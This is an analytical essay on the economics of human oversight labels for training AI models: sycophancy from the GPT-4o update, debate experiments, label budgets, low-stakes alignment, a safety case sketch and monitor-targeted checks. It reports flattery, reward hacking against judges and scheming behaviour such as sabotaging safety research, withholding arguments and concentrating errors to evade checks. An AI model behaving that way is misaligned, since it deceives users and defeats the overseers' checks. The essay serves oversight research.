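OpenAI finished rolling out one of these updates on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI calls sycophancy. By Sunday, two days later, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning users to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

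The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

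A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the policy's reward is a weighted average of a primary score and a user score, and w is the weight of the user score. A flattering reply scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the primary score and 1.5 higher on the user score. Its total advantage is

−0.5·(1 − w) + 1.5·w = 2w − 0.5

The honest reply wins if w is below 0.25, and the flattering one wins if w is above it. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse what the policy learns, even if neither score changes. OpenAI has not published its weights or said how many ratings it used.

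OpenAI's review missed the problem partly because one of its main checks, a trial with users, relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and users liked the new version by those measures. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead because users had reacted well. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

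OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, according to a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its community forum. That statement describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of OpenAI's training, while the later account describes them as new in this update, so it is unclear how much earlier versions had learned from them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

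The incident shows that labels can be free, fresh and plentiful and still reward the wrong behaviour, a kind of error that the term k/√N does not include. It is unclear how much of the damage came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its account as an early assessment.

### Learning from complaints

Users also show what they think within the conversation, when they correct the model or ask again. In a set of 88,920 real conversations with ChatGPT, about 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. *DRIFT* uses the expressions of dissatisfaction as labels. GPT-4 identified them using criteria it derived from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, so the labels may carry the biases of the people who click those buttons.

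Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 491 cases in which a second answer satisfied the user after a complaint about the first. They then ran two rounds of DPO. In each round, the policy saw the complaint and an instruction to improve, wrote a new answer to every prompt that had drawn a complaint, and was trained to prefer the new answer to the old one. Both rounds used the same roughly 11,000 complaints, so each complaint supported two policy samples.

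The method assumes the new answer is better, and no overseer checks whether it is. On WildBench, a test built from real user requests, the smaller model's score still rose from 48.7 to 51.7 and the larger model's from 55.1 to 58.3. Iterative DPO, which had the policy write both answers in each pair, left both models below their starting scores after two rounds on the same complaints. WildBench draws its requests from the same collection of conversations as the complaints, which probably favours the method.

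Results on AlpacaEval 2 were less clear. The smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but after a correction for response length it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so part of the gain came from longer answers. The smaller model had already reached 42.1% on the corrected measure after the first stage of training, which used 491 pairs. The larger model scored 45.8% after that stage, then fell slightly to 44.9% after two more rounds on 11,000 complaints.

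## When a label takes hours of expert work

Users and AI judges supply labels for nothing or for a few cents, but some responses are too hard for either to judge well. Even an expert may need hours to find out whether a large code change hides a security flaw, or whether an experiment supports its conclusion. The table shows how many expert labels $500,000 buys at different reviewing times. It assumes a run of 1 million policy samples and a rate of $166.50 an hour, the earlier estimate of what the average Mercor expert would cost a developer.

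| Time per label | Cost per label | Labels for $500,000 | Policy samples per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $13.88 | 36,000 | 28 |
| 1 hour | $166.50 | 3,000 | 333 |
| 4 hours | $666 | 750 | 1,330 |
| 8 hours | $1,332 | 375 | 2,660 |

A review could plausibly take a whole day. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI research agent whose tasks would each take a person 5 to 15 days.

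Two methods let an overseer judge such work without redoing it. In AI-assisted critique, a model points out flaws in a response, and the overseer reads the critique with the response. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Labels made with either method are more expensive than a quick choice between two responses, because the overseer has more to read and the developer pays to generate the critiques or arguments. These labels should still cost less than ones that require an unaided investigation.

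*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It measures how many bits of a debate transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right answer. For any yes-or-no question that a logic circuit can compute, that number grows at most with the logarithm of the circuit's size, so a circuit a thousand times larger adds about ten bits, up to a constant factor. The measure doesn't include the time needed to check each bit, and one bit could stand for a claim that takes an expert an hour to check.

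### How many judgements the experiments used

In recent debate experiments, people supplied at most hundreds of judgements and AI models supplied the rest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) has the largest human set, with 507 judgements, alongside more than 75,000 from AI judges. Each participant judged one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, and chose between a true and a false statement. About half started with a mistaken belief about the subject.

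Reading the debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Those percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after it, so the main result is a net gain of 15 correct answers. Accuracy did not improve in a set-up called consultancy, where a single model argued for one answer.

An overseer who is right 57.6% of the time gives poor labels, and better ones cost more. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they were only 27.6% of the total, so a developer who kept only those would pay about 3.6 times as much per label. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3% but used several judgements per label. Replacing people with AI judges did not reliably help. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet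 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used only AI judges, on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with checkable answers. They paired a stronger model with a weaker judge in five combinations. In three, debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

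A single critique brought almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If this holds for human overseers, a developer could save most of the reading time that debate requires. The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the policy for flawed work.

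Neither experiment trained a policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one at Google DeepMind without human labels, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved mathematics problems and, under a different prompt, criticized its own solutions. A smaller, frozen model read each solution and its critique and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the remainder. Each solution therefore had eight labels, if each vote counts as one.

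The critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer than in training without it, where the policy soon overoptimized against the judge. Accuracy held near its peak of 74.7% instead of declining, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers. The critic learns alongside the solver, so the judge receives new arguments as the policy changes, without anyone supplying new labels. The method needed careful balancing because in early runs the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 150 words. These results come from problems with a single right answer, where a critic can point to a definite mistake.

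### A few good labels or many weak ones

With a fixed budget, a developer can buy a few careful labels, many hasty ones or a mixture. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured which works best on language tasks with two possible answers. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and 10 cents for a weak one. The weak labels came from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters that had learned each task from 8,000 correctly labeled examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones.

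The table gives, for each budget, the mixture with the highest accuracy on new questions. The label counts are calculated from the best share of weak labels, assuming the whole budget was spent.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Correct labels | Weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 0 | 170 | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 0 | 650 | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | About 135 | About 1,220 | 77% |
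| $1,025 | 30% | About 980 | About 420 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 4,097 | 0 | 87% |

A tiny budget cannot buy enough correct labels to teach the task, so it is better spent on many weak ones. At around $257, about half the money buys enough weak labels to teach the model most of what they can, and the other half is better spent on correct labels. From about $1,000, the developer can afford enough correct labels to train the model almost fully, and weak labels take 4% of the money or less.

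If a correct label is a one-hour expert review costing $166.50, a weak label would cost $16.65, close to the price of a five-minute expert comparison. Mixing the two would then work best for budgets between about $43,000 and $170,000. Above that, careful reviews alone would work best, so a $500,000 budget would go entirely to them.

Those thresholds depend on the model and the labels. On a test of general knowledge, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, but 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter version knew. Larger models may therefore need fewer labels to reach the point where only quality matters. Better weak labels also narrowed the range in which a mixture did best. Asking for correct labels on the examples the model was least sure about, a simple form of active selection, added 2 points at $257, but results varied by about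 that much between repeated runs.

Mallen and Belrose tested tasks that a pretrained model already partly understands, and a small model's mistakes may differ from those of a hurried person. More importantly for RLHF, they did not train a policy against their classifiers. The experiment gives good evidence about how to spend a labeling budget before policy training, but little evidence about how long the resulting reward model would last.

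### Generalizing from a small set

A developer can also leave most examples unlabelled and rely on a strong model to extend the overseers' judgements to them. This builds on OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), in which GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 and solved hard problems that the smaller model had failed.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's Superalignment team, suggested that people judge a set of debates and that the developer's most powerful model learn from those judgements to judge new debates. Leike gives no figure for the share that people should label. If a developer spent $166,500 on 1,000 one-hour judgements and the model then scored a million debates, the amortization ratio would be 1,000. Ziegler and colleagues' highest ratio was 400.

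Leike himself notes that his team had not yet studied whether a reward model trained this way would withstand optimization. Another problem is that the technique requires what he calls a "leap of faith on generalization". On questions that nobody can check, a developer has only evidence from other questions, and a highly capable model might recognise which questions cannot be checked. Leike is not a fan of taking that leap, but he thinks the technique is still useful for reducing the number of labels that better oversight needs, or for checking a model that the developer trained in another way.

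Ansh Radhakrishnan, in *Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), proposes labeling questions from difficult fields where answers are easier to check, such as the design of secure cryptographic protocols. These fields may be easier to check because people have worked on them for longer. Overseers could give strong labels there, and the developer would hope that the model's good behavior generalizes to equally hard fields that are difficult to check, such as AI safety research. Radhakrishnan expects this to be easier than generalizing from easy questions to hard ones, but offers it as an intuition without an experiment.

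The approach is weakest against a scheming model, one that deliberately misleads its overseers. Such a model could probably tell the two fields apart, behave well on cryptography and sabotage the safety research. Radhakrishnan says it is unclear how anyone could become confident that generalization works on a scheming model.

### Fresh labels and average behaviour

Paul Christiano, who led the Atari experiments, makes a different argument in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He accepts that a model may behave badly in new situations, and he relies on retraining to correct it before it does much harm. He calls a setting low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little, so that overseers care only about average behaviour over a long period.

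Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and k the number of decisions the model makes before it can train on the results of an earlier one. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that always behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of

ρ · k · √T

The delay k works like a refresh interval. Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and the model makes 1 million decisions. With the constant set to one, the formula gives a total of $100,000 for a k of 100, which is 10% of the $1 million worst case, and $10,000 for a k of 10. The total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so after 100 million decisions a k of 100 gives 1% of the worst case.

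Training needs an unbiased estimate of how good the model's own outputs are, which labels on an older policy's outputs cannot supply. Fresh labels on a random sample can, because every output is equally likely to be chosen. A smaller sample gives a noisier estimate, so if overseers label one output in 100, the bound becomes about ten times as large.

The argument depends first on the stakes being low. An agent that can delete a company's data or copy itself to another machine could do lasting damage in a few actions, even if it performed well on average.

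The labels must also be right on average. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute the true value of a decision whose consequences take years to appear, so he aims only to match an aligned model, as judged by the best available estimate. Random mistakes cancel out over many labels, but shared ones, such as Ziegler's labelers' preference for copied sentences, don't. Christiano also warns that a society with slow-moving safeguards could still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

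Finally, retraining has to work. Mathematicians have proved the √T bound for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the best solution, but training a neural network is not convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway, since anything that training fails to find would hold back aligned and unaligned models alike. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence against this when their collapsed policies did not recover with fresh labels, although the policies had drifted very far between refreshes.

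### A safety case that relies on continued training

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, use Christiano's argument in a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper after perhaps 12 hours. The company then resets the datacentre.

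In this sketch, the developer trains the agent through debate before a simulated judge, a model that imitates human judges. After deployment, every answer and action also goes through debate, and the developer retrains the agent every k steps. The agent's final paper must pass several more debates before anyone uses it. Human judgements influence the process through the simulated judge, which reviews all of the agent's work rather than a random sample.

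The argument has four main claims, and the researchers list possible objections to each.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play nearly as well as they can | Evidence that neither debater is passing up better strategies | A model could avoid its best arguments so that training never reinforces them, and no reliable method yet rules this out |
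| Good play produces correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases | A proof about the rules of the debate, and tests of human judges | A debater may win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find, and judges may share biases |
| The error rate stays low after deployment | Continued retraining on current work | Retraining has to come often enough, and it cannot undo a single disastrous error |
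| A low error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Misleading but technically true statements could add up, and copies of the agent might coordinate despite the resets |

The recent experiments bear mainly on the second claim. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics runs suggest that debate can keep a weak judge useful under training pressure. But participants in Carro and colleagues' experiment were still wrong 42% of the time after reading a debate, and a simulated judge that imitated them would be wrong about as often.

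The fourth claim also requires the errors to be spread across runs. Suppose a run takes 10,000 actions, sabotage needs 50 bad ones, and the average error rate is 0.1%. Runs then average ten errors each, too few for sabotage. But 100 runs contain 1,000 errors, and a scheming agent could put all of them into one run without changing the average rate. The developer would need separate evidence that this cannot happen.

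Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques and would not cover the most dangerous systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly, arguing that AI researchers have mostly used them to justify systems after developing them, whereas safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to this sketch than to most, because the developer has to design training and deployment around the argument.

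### What clean checks can prove

Random checks also limit how many failures can remain among the outputs that nobody has checked. Suppose a policy fails at a rate f, and overseers check N outputs chosen at random. The chance that all N are clean is

(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−f·N)

This chance falls to 5% when f·N is about 3. If N checks find no failure, the overseers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For a run of M samples, that means at most about 3M/N failures, or three times the number of samples per check.

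With 20,000 clean checks, the failure rate is below 0.015%, which still allows up to 300 failures among 2,000,000 samples. The table gives the limits for other numbers of clean checks, with the cost if each check takes an expert an hour.

| Clean random checks | Cost | Failure rate below | Failures possible in 2,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | $62,000 | 0.8% | 16,000 |
| 3,000 | $500,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
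| 20,000 | $3.3 million | 0.015% | 300 |
| 300,000 | $50 million | 0.001% | 20 |

In a low-stakes setting, 300 failures may be acceptable. If each costs at most $10, together they cost at most $3,000, far less than the checks. But when a single failure could be a catastrophe, even 300,000 checks that find no failures are too few.

These limits assume that overseers recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 600, and the checks set no limit on a kind of failure they never recognise. Finding one failure in 20,000 checks raises the limit from 300 to about 470. The checks also cover the whole run, not just the latest policy. If overseers make 2,000 checks in each of ten rounds, they know only that the failure rate of the final round's policy is below 0.15%.

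### Checks aimed at likely failures

Random checks find few rare failures. If 300 failures exist among 2,000,000 samples, 20,000 random checks will find about three. Suppose an AI monitor instead ranks every output by how suspicious it looks, and experts check the top 20,000. If that group contains 80% of the failures, the experts will find 240, and each will provide a label where the reward model most needs correcting.

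The calculation also changes when the checks find no failures. Suppose the checks catch each failure independently with probability r. If the run contains F failures, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)^F. The table shows the largest F for which that chance is at least 5%.

| Share of failures that the checks would catch | Failures possible after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1% (random checks of 20,000 outputs) | 298 |
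| 10% | 28 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 1 |

The same 20,000 checks can therefore leave room for 298 failures or for one, depending on how well the monitor selects outputs to check. For random checks, r is known in advance because it equals the fraction of outputs checked. For targeted checks, the developer has to estimate r, for example by planting known failures and counting how many the monitor flags, but real failures may not resemble the planted ones. Training can also make the estimate too optimistic, since it discourages the failures the monitor catches but not those it misses. If r falls below 1%, targeted checks do worse than random ones.

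Targeted labels also misrepresent average behaviour because they include too many suspicious outputs. Christiano's argument requires an estimate that is right on average, so the developer must weight each label by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose experts check all of the 10,000 most suspicious outputs and 10,000 chosen at random from the other 1,990,000. Each label in the first group then counts once, and each in the second counts 199 times. If the experts find no failures in the random group, up to about 600 may remain among the outputs that the monitor did not flag. That is twice the limit from 20,000 random checks that found no failures, but the experts also find every failure they can recognise among the 10,000 most suspicious outputs.
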